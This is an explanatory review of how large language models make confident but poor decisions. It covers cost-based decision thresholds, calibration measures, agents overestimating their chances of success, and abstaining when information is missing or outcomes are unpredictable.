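# Decision-making blind spots in large language models and how to find them

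## What counts as a confident but poor decision

Developers now build large language models into systems that make decisions, such as an assistant that recommends whether to escalate a patient's care, or a fraud filter that blocks or passes a payment. To decide well, the model must estimate how likely the relevant event is, weigh how bad each possible mistake would be, and choose an action based on both. It can estimate the likelihood well and still choose badly, and its reply may sound just as confident as when it chooses well.

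A decision blind spot is a recurring kind of case in which a model commits to a choice that is poor given the information and stakes it had, without signalling doubt. This is a working definition, because the literature has no settled one. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early formal version for software agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator. In its example, an agent trained in a driving simulator without ambulances can't tell a street with an ambulance from one without, so on a real road it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. That agent lacks the information it needs, whereas the language models of interest here usually have it. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses the phrase for computer-terminal tasks on which small models fall behind the strongest ones, and *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) uses it for errors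 that a given detection method cannot catch. A finding about blind spots in one of these senses is therefore little evidence about the others.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

In the definition, "poor" describes the choice, not its result. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) argues that information that arrives after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality, since nobody could have used it. People find this hard to apply. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both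 versions. Across all matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 points. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a pre-registered replication with 692 participants. Poker players call this mistake "resulting", a term the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) borrows to warn managers against it.

Outcomes have two legitimate uses in judging decisions. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result can be some evidence of what the decision-maker knew, if the judge has nothing better. Results over a series of similar decisions also show whether the probabilities were right. Most tests of language models use outcomes in this second way, scoring stated probabilities against hundreds of them. The first use is weaker for a language model than for a person because the tester wrote the prompt and can see the evidence in it, though nobody can fully list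 what the model learned in training.

### The decision threshold

Many decisions come down to acting or holding back when one event is uncertain. Let p be the probability of the event. Acting when the event was not going to happen is a needless action, or false positive, with cost c_FP. Holding back when it does happen is a missed case, or false negative, with cost c_FN. Both figures count the loss relative to the better action in the same situation, so the correct choice costs zero. The expected costs are then:

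- acting: (1 − p) × c_FP
- holding back: p × c_FN

Acting is at least as good as holding back when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on how much worse a missed case is than a needless action. If a missed case is r times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). Medical statisticians also use this relation in reverse, to infer the ratio from the threshold. A man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his cancer risk was at least 20% implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains. With more than two options, the rule becomes to choose the one with the lowest expected cost, which Elkan (2001) set out for machine-learning classifiers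 in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) test models on this rule and then train small ones to follow it. In one case, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses in two semesters, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for needless support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or 0.091.

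If a model believes there is a 30% chance that the student will drop out, offering support has an expected loss of 0.7 × 100 = 70, and holding back has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. A model that holds back therefore has a regret of 230, where regret is the expected utility lost by not choosing the best available option. (Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, and a loss is a utility with its sign reversed.) Offering support is the right choice even though seven times out of ten the student would have stayed anyway and the support will look wasted. If the believed chance is 10%, holding back is still wrong, but the regret is only 10, so a simple count of wrong choices can mix near-ties with serious errors.

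### Where a decision can go wrong

Suppose the evidence supports 30% and the model answers "hold". Several faults lead to that answer, so we cannot tell from the answer alone which one occurred.

The belief may be wrong. If a model estimates the risk at 5%, its expected loss is 50 from holding back and 95 from offering support, so holding back follows correctly from a mistaken estimate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found this pattern when models chose whether to attempt tasks. The choices roughly fitted the models' own estimates of success, but those estimates were too optimistic. A wrong belief leads to a poor decision only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. A model that estimated the student's risk at 60% would be just as far from the evidence as one that estimated 0%, but it would still offer support.

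The belief may also shift when only the stakes change. A model might give 30% when the prompt contains only the student's record, but 8% when it also mentions costs. The costs carry no information about the student, so the drop is unjustified, and in this case it reverses the action. To detect such shifts, Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability in one conversation and present the same evidence with costs in a new one. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they average five answers to estimate the probability without costs, then compare any shift with the variation expected from chance alone.

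A third model might consistently assign a probability of 30% but weigh the two possible errors wrongly. If it treats them as equally bad, its threshold for acting is 0.5, so it does not act. If the prompt specifies how bad each error is, the model has misread it. Otherwise, the model has used its own priorities, which the user may never see.

A model may also fail to act on its own estimates. For example, it may report a probability of 30% and repeat both costs correctly, yet hold back even though those numbers favor acting. This mismatch between the stated probability and the action is a belief–action gap. An observer can't easily distinguish it from misjudged utilities unless the model also states the costs it used.

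Finally, the model may fail to notice that information it needs is missing. Yamin and colleagues replace the cost of needless support in the student case with a sentence saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. This leaves no threshold for the decision, so the correct reply gives a probability, names the missing cost and makes no choice. A model that answers "hold" has no grounds for doing so, even if the true cost would have made holding back correct.

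The model may also lack facts about the student, and a probability alone does not show whether it does. If the model has every relevant record and three in ten such students leave, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that no available information could remove it, as with the next toss of a fair coin. If the university holds an unread letter in which the student asks to withdraw, the 30% reflects missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The same threshold applies in both cases if the decision cannot wait, but if it can, getting the letter first may be better than either option.

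*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual mathematical account, which imagines many models that all fit the training data. If every model gives an event a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half give it 0 and half give it 1, the average is still 0.5, but the uncertainty comes entirely from disagreement between the models, which more data could resolve. A company deploys only one model, so in practice researchers can only approximate this split. Lin and colleagues also count ambiguous requests as aleatoric, which fits the definition poorly because asking the user often clears them up. They sensibly advise agents to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and to search or hand over the task when a fact is missing. High confidence does not rule out either problem. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and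 colleagues, 2024) points out that models may confidently answer questions with no determinate answer, such as the exact weight of a watermelon.

### Obtaining a model's confidence

"Confidence" can refer to two quantities. A model may assign a 30% probability to a student dropping out and report 95% confidence that offering support is the right action. The first number is the model's belief about an event, and the second is its stated confidence in an answer. The two are consistent, and a test has to specify which one the model should report.

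The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the numbers are coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B label the sentiment of short texts. It gave only eight different confidence values across the entire dataset, and more than half the time it gave exactly 95%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for models that reason at length before answering. If the decision threshold is 0.091, whether a model rounds to 5% or 10% determines the action. The number may also have little to do with the case at hand. In *LLM Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know*, a small model working on clinical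 data stated confidence between 0.856 and 0.937, whether its accuracy was 49% or 75.3%. The stated probability also may not be what governs the model's choices, a concern that Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) examine directly in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

A second method uses the model's own probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can look up the probability of the chosen answer. This gives a fine-grained number without extra computation. However, Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that do not return these probabilities. *CLSGen* (2026) notes that the probabilities also depend on how the software cuts words into tokens and do not reflect the full reasoning behind an answer. A model can also split its probability between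 "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the probability of each wording even when the model is certain of the answer.

Repeated sampling puts the same question to the model several times and counts how often the answers agree. Four samples take about four times as much compute as one. Chauhan sorts wrong answers by whether they stay the same across samples. If a wrong answer changes, sampling can detect it even when the token probabilities are high. If it stays the same but has a low token probability, only the token probability reveals the error. Neither method detects a wrong answer that stays the same and has a high token probability, so catching it takes an outside check, for instance by a second model with different training.

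Studies disagree about which method is best. One reason, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), is that the ranking can change with how researchers compare the methods, even when the answers are identical.

### Calibration and what it leaves out

Several measures compare a model's probabilities with outcomes. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability come true. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties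 counting half, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

In a hypothetical class of ten students, four of the five in a high-risk group drop out, as does one of the five in a low-risk group. Three forecasters each estimate the students' probabilities of dropping out, then apply the correct threshold for the costs.

| Forecast for low-risk and high-risk group | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Total cost if needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout 1,000 | Total cost if both errors cost 100 |
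|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 500 | 200 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 500 | 500 |
| 60% and 90% | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.80 | 500 | 500 |

For the first forecaster, each group contains four expected outcomes with a squared error of 0.04 each and one surprise with a squared error of 0.64. The errors add up to 1.60 over ten students, so the Brier score is 0.16. Of the 25 pairs of a dropout and a non-dropout, 16 are in the right order, 8 are tied and 1 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 20/25, with each tie counted as half. The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives the university no information about who is at risk. The third ranks the students as well as the first but overstates every risk.

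ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped. If the first forecaster swapped the two numbers, giving the low-risk group 80% and the high-risk group 20%, the ECE would be 0.6 with two groups. It would be zero with all ten students in one group, because the errors would cancel.

The measures can diverge widely. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of solving 87 open problems in geometry. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of the problems. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that answering "50%" every time would score. The AUROC was 0.714, however, so the estimates were still of some use for deciding which problems to try first. Signals of error were weaker in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), where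 DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions without the definitions they relied on. Its stated confidence and its disagreement across ten samples each separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only about 0.62.

None of these measures includes the costs of a decision. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it would decide poorly if it acted only above 50% when a missed dropout costs ten times as much as needless support. It would support five students, one needlessly, and miss one dropout, at a total cost of 1,100. With the correct threshold, the total would be 500 for both the first forecaster and the third, whose probabilities are inflated. Language models can fail in the same way, since good calibration does not predict that a model's actions will fit its stated probabilities.

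Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, build a measure for the choice between answering and abstaining that does account for the consequences of errors. A correct answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile exactly when the probability of being right is at least t. They then average over all values of t, to cover users who tolerate errors as well as users who can accept almost none. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −1.40 and one given with 99% scores −3.62, while the squared error in the Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. Models with similar ECE can therefore score very differently on this measure, because a few extremely confident errors barely change the average gap between confidence and accuracy but do great damage to anyone who acts on them.

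## Overestimating their own success

An agent that may decline a task or stop partway through needs to estimate its chance of success, p. The decision threshold applies here too, with success as the uncertain event. If a success earns g, a failure costs l and declining earns nothing, an attempt makes money on average when p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l). If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $1, the threshold is 50%. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 80% expects to earn 60 cents per attempt. If it actually succeeds 35% of the time, it loses an average of 30 cents per attempt, and it will keep accepting such tasks until its estimate falls below 50%.

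The decision to continue a task should take into account only the remaining cost, since money already spent can't be recovered. If finishing costs another $40 of computing time and a correct result is worth $100, the agent should continue only if its chance of success is above 40%. If the agent estimates its chance at 67% when it is really 35%, continuing appears to gain $27 on average but actually loses $5. An inflated estimate also prevents the agent from asking for help if it is instructed to hand over tasks when its confidence is low.

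Such decisions are easier to fix if the estimates still rank tasks correctly. If an agent estimates a 90% chance of success on tasks it usually solves and 70% on tasks it usually fails, raising the threshold to 80% separates the two groups, but if it estimates 80% for both, no threshold can separate them. Researchers therefore report both overconfidence, which is the average estimate minus the actual success rate, and AUROC, which measures how well the estimates rank successes above failures.

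### Predicting success before an attempt

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on programming tasks. In the first, models read 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark and estimated their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The researchers warned them in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Each model then attempted the problems separately. The researchers tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They switched off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't use it to solve a problem before predicting whether they would succeed. The results therefore describe reasoning models only with hidden reasoning switched off.

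Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the problems better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and ranking seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, but several of their models still ranked the problems more accurately than most Claude models.

### Accepting contracts after earlier failures

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. Its earlier decisions, code and results stayed in its context, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures on accepted contracts as evidence of overconfidence.

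To set the true chance of success at 50%, Barkan and colleagues collected 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They then built 2⁹ = 512 series of contracts, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems. (They adjusted the problems slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) Accepting or declining every contract earns nothing on average, while perfect choices earn 50 cents per offer. This design leaves out problems that some models solve and others fail. Those are probably harder to judge, so choosing well may be harder with real contracts.

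All the models kept predicting a success rate above 50%, even after a run of failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also greatly increased their profits. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

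Barkan and colleagues explain the sharp drop in acceptances by risk aversion. For each running total of profit w, they looked for the stated probability that best separated accepted from declined contracts. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. A model whose estimate is exactly at its threshold t should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u is the utility of a running total, the utility it expects to gain from success must then equal the utility it expects to lose from failure:

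t × (u(w + 1) − u(w)) = (1 − t) × (u(w) − u(w − 1)).

The scale of utility is arbitrary, so they set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and calculated the other values from these. Suppose a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 0.75. Then 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × (0 − u(−1)), so u(−1) = −3, and losing the first dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. If this model's estimates fall from 80% to 70%, it switches from accepting to declining. A model that maximized average profit would have a threshold of 0.5 and accept in both cases. According to the fitted utilities, every model was risk averse at every level of profit, though most were less so once they had lost more than $2.

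Accepting fewer contracts raised profits because the models could already rank contracts, to some extent, by their chance of success. If a model accepts half the contracts and can solve 70% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 20 cents per contract offered. AUROC improved only slightly over the nine contracts, so most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts rather than from ranking them better.

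The high thresholds could also arise because the model discounts its own inflated probabilities. If a model succeeds only half the time when it states 80%, it should require a stated 80% before accepting, even if it cares only about average profit. Stated probabilities and choices are not enough to distinguish this from a dislike of losses. The model also wrote its probability and decision in the same line, which makes them more likely to agree than if they came from separate conversations, so the finding that decisions roughly fitted the stated probabilities is limited to this format.

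### Updating during a long task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better once they have started working on a problem. They used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in software projects. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could each take up to 70 actions per task, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate of their chances after every action.

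All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they later solved. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose to similar levels on tasks they later failed. For several models, it recovered when they were asked to reflect on their finished work. Models that reason at length did no better than the others, and some did worse.

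In a second study, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the estimates came from a separate copy of the model that did the work. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Before the work began, the estimating copy could read the project's files but not run code. During the work it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change, called a patch. The table gives its average estimate at each point, with AUROC in brackets.

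| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Reviewing the patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
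| Searching the patch for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models became less confident as they worked, but this was a poor warning of failure because confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. The average confidence levels of the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's estimates dropped by 46 points on successful attempts and 38 points on failed ones, so a large drop was, if anything, weak evidence of success. Stopping Claude whenever its confidence fell below 30% would have discarded many good solutions.

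The falling estimates brought the averages closer to the truth. GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence shrank from 32 points to 12 between the first and last checks during the work, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would bring the same benefit without requiring any knowledge of a particular attempt. Claude's average estimate then jumped from 17% to 61% when the estimating copy saw a finished patch, so its earlier doubt may have reflected the work being incomplete, which is equally true of good and bad attempts. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

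Seeing a finished patch can also lead a model to overlook a difficulty it had noticed beforehand. In one task involving dark mode in a web browser, the estimating copy gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the solution needed a technical setting that it could not look up. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Across the three models, AUROC was slightly higher before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the difference could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

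Asking the reviewer to search for bugs lowered its estimates but roughly doubled the cost per task. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on faulty ones, so simply rescaling the original estimates would have worked as well. Gemini's fell by 5 points on correct patches and 18 on faulty ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. This larger drop on faulty patches would be useful if it held up in a larger sample. Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

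Results are similar on other kinds of task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked several measures of uncertainty through long research tasks and concluded that early readings cannot predict failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that a small untrained agent's step-by-step confidence predicted failure about as well as chance in three simulated environments, with AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. Hathidara also distinguishes recognizing that a task is hard from recognizing that the current attempt is failing. An agent can choose tasks well with only the first ability, but it needs the second to know when to start over.

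### Hard questions, easy questions and people

Overconfidence depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Overall, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest Llama model were underconfident.

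Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty alone. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached. It predicts their age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. The models' average confidence rose from 34.2% for the 1-year margin to 80.5% for the 20-year margin, but the true probability rose much more, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

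Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect in people. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so estimates are too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This is a problem for decisions because the overestimate is largest where success is least likely and declining the task would help most. It also makes studies difficult to compare, since almost any imperfect forecaster will look overconfident on a benchmark where models solve about a quarter of the tasks.

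Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models, and their average confidence of 53.5% almost matched their score of 54.2%. Barkan and colleagues found no such advantage on software tasks. A likely reason is that a model can calculate the chance of dying within a given age range, especially if it saw life tables in training, whereas its success on a software task depends on obstacles it hasn't met yet.

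*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by Bittel, describes a study in which Carnegie Mellon University researchers gave people and four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) the same tasks, including trivia, football predictions and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both people and chatbots tended to overestimate how well they would do. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates. For example, lead researcher Trent Cash says, people might expect 18 correct answers, get 15, and then guess that they got 16. The chatbots tended to raise their estimates, if they changed them at all. Gemini expected to identify 10.03 of 20 sketches on average, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

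Not every comparison favored people. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an earlier presentation of the work, reported that on football games ChatGPT was well calibrated, Google's Bard was marginally overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. All three were poor at telling which of their predictions would prove right. The Carnegie Mellon tasks did not include programming, and Barkan and colleagues tested no human programmers, so neither study shows whether people judge their own success at coding tasks better than models do.

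### A chess game with a hidden king

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) reports a much more extreme figure. Models played a chess variant in which each side can secretly transfer royal status from its king to another piece, and whoever captures the royal piece wins. Each turn, the model chose a move and gave the probability that each opposing piece was royal. Capturing a piece to which it had given 60% therefore implied a 60% chance of winning on that move.

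Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had judged at least 50% likely to be royal, but only one of them was. None of the 22 captured in a first batch of games were royal, and one of the 40 in a second batch was. A calibrated model would have captured at least 31 royal pieces on average.

Part of the shortfall comes from looking only at captures, because a piece open to capture is less likely to be the royal one. The task may also have been nearly impossible. Once secret transfers were possible, no predictor Joshi tried, including a program with access to the game's internal records, reliably did better than assigning the same probability to each of the opponent's pieces. The model was wrong to state high confidence when the evidence supported almost none.

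The captures may have been reasonable, since taking an ordinary piece is often a good move. In one game, the model assigned probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and zero to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for tactical reasons, and won because that piece was royal. The 1-in-62 figure therefore measures the model's beliefs, and it would take a separate analysis of the moves to show how often those beliefs led to bad play.

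Other models did better, but on very few captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 22% to 79%. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 4 of 10 with a higher limit on response length, so settings may matter as much as the choice of model.

Flash-Lite also did badly on the multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), where its stated confidence had little relationship to its accuracy. Joshi argues that general overconfidence cannot explain the chess result, because about 99% of the model's excess Brier score came from high-confidence captures. But the Brier score squares errors, so a few confident mistakes would dominate any model's score. A wrong prediction at 80% confidence adds 0.64 to the total, while one at 10% adds only 0.01. Joshi also notes that nothing yet links performance in this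 game to any practical task.

### Newer and more capable models

A more capable model does not always judge its own chances better. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so Opus must have led because its confidence estimates were better.

The same model's measured calibration can also vary widely between tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when it filled gaps in proofs. Kaddour and colleagues measured 0.37 when the model reviewed patches. The two tests differ in difficulty and in how the model was asked for its confidence, but the contrast shows that a calibration score on one task reveals little about calibration on another.

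The much newer ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was also far too optimistic about the open geometry problems in the study by Khaitan and colleagues. It solved three of the 61 problems it rated below 70%, and three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%. If it had attempted only the 17 problems it rated 75% or higher, it would have solved four (24%), compared with 7% of the rest. Its mistakes often came from treating a plausible plan as a nearly complete proof. It reduced the only problem it rated at 90% to inequalities that it could not prove.

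The gap was probably wider because the model picked these 100 problems itself, choosing ones it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Choosing problems this way favors those where the model's estimate is too high, even if its errors average out over all problems. An agent that chooses its own tasks from a long list will face the same effect, so it may succeed less often than it predicts even if it is well calibrated on tasks that other people assign.

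In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models to rebuild computer programs from working copies and documentation, then estimate their own scores from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its score, sometimes giving itself more than 90 when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. These were preliminary studies, and the main experiments with the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tested how well the models judged time instead.

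Opus 5's modest estimates may reflect progress, but the hard–easy effect could also explain them. The model scored 96.8% on these tasks, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left it almost no room to overestimate. Both models did badly on one task, rebuilding the software behind the PHP programming language. Each estimated its score at around 70%, but the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

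## Deciding when information is missing or fabricated

A model can make a bad decision because the prompt leaves out a fact the choice depends on, or because the question concerns an outcome nobody can predict, such as whether a share price will be higher in two weeks. Searching can't settle an unpredictable question, so a good reply is either that the outcome is unpredictable or a probability close to how often such outcomes occur.

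### Medical questions without the right answer

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions based on Indian medical entrance exams. In one test they only added warnings to the questions, which ranged from a mild note that some details may be incomplete to a strong one that the information may not be enough to diagnose with certainty. The researchers did not remove any clinical facts, so this test shows how models react to a change of wording, although the paper presents the work as a study of missing clinical information.

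In the other test, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing this option as a correct abstention.

| | Accuracy, no warning → strongest warning | Average confidence, no warning → strongest warning | Abstained when the right option was gone | Wrong with confidence above 80% when the right option was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
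| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy falls as uncertainty increases, but the warnings hardly changed accuracy. They removed no information, so the models had little reason to lower their confidence either. The main problem in this test was that every model except GPT-5 was overconfident from the start, Mistral by 49 points. The warnings did help a little, cutting GPT-4o mini's share of confident wrong answers from 24.8% to 16.2%. Its average confidence fell by only 4 points, so many of its answers were probably close to the 80% cutoff.

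Deleting the correct option had a much larger effect. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained clearly more often than the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four options. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the complete questions but abstained half as often as GPT-4o. Its average confidence did fall to 69%, so relatively few of its wrong answers were confident. The figures for Llama 3 are unreliable, since the paper reports more confident wrong answers (82.8%) than wrong answers in total (79.8%).

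Token probabilities would have exposed some of this false confidence. Mistral's stated confidence averaged 99.8%, while the token probability of its chosen option averaged 65.7%. For GPT-4o the two figures were almost the same, at 86.3% and 88.3%, so comparing them would not have helped.

The abstention option also described the situation poorly. If a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and "vitamin C" isn't listed, the question still contains enough information to answer it. A model that reads the option literally might reject it and pick the nearest alternative. "None of the above" would have been fairer, and models might have selected it more often.

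Withholding a fact is a more direct test. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* withheld definitions, and Yamin and colleagues withheld information about how serious an error would be, then trained small models to notice that it was missing.

### Unpredictable questions with increasing amounts of data

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) studied questions that more information could not settle. In the main experiment, 12 large models acted as analysts for a client who asked whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days. Such short-term movements are close to a coin toss. The 40 cases were split evenly between rises and falls, and all dated from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes.

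A model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline by telling the client that the outcome was unpredictable. According to the prompt, the search tool could not return future events. Aggarwal therefore treats declining as the only correct choice and calls any decision to answer a "commitment". Each model received every case with four different amounts of data.

| Data in the prompt | Commitment |
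|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Current price and price ten trading days earlier | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The full panel contained figures that traders use, such as moving averages of the price, a momentum score and trading volume, as well as a label such as "BEAR_VOLATILE". The low rate for the wrong asset's panel shows that models process the panel's contents well enough to detect an obvious mismatch.

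In a smaller experiment with seven models and 16 cryptocurrency cases, commitment rose with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

The effect also appeared outside the stock market. Between the bare question and the fullest panel, commitment rose from 9.4% to 34.7% for cryptocurrency prices 30 days ahead, from 4.2% to 36.8% for sports matches and from 9.1% to 55.7% for rain ten days ahead. The weather result is the largest but the weakest evidence, because its panel included a chance of rain from a forecasting model, and such forecasts have some skill even ten days ahead. A language model that read "24%" and answered "24%" may have used the forecast properly, but its answer was scored as a failure. Aggarwal acknowledges this, and also had no recorded outcomes to check that the weather and sports questions were unpredictable. The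 cryptocurrency questions had recorded outcomes, so they are the best evidence that the effect extends beyond stocks.

As a control, the models also saw questions they could answer from the panels, such as whether the momentum score was above 42.6. They answered 859 of 864 and got one wrong, so they were not misreading the data. But looking up a number is much easier than judging whether a forecast is possible, so the control is weak evidence of how models would handle questions that they could answer only with difficulty.

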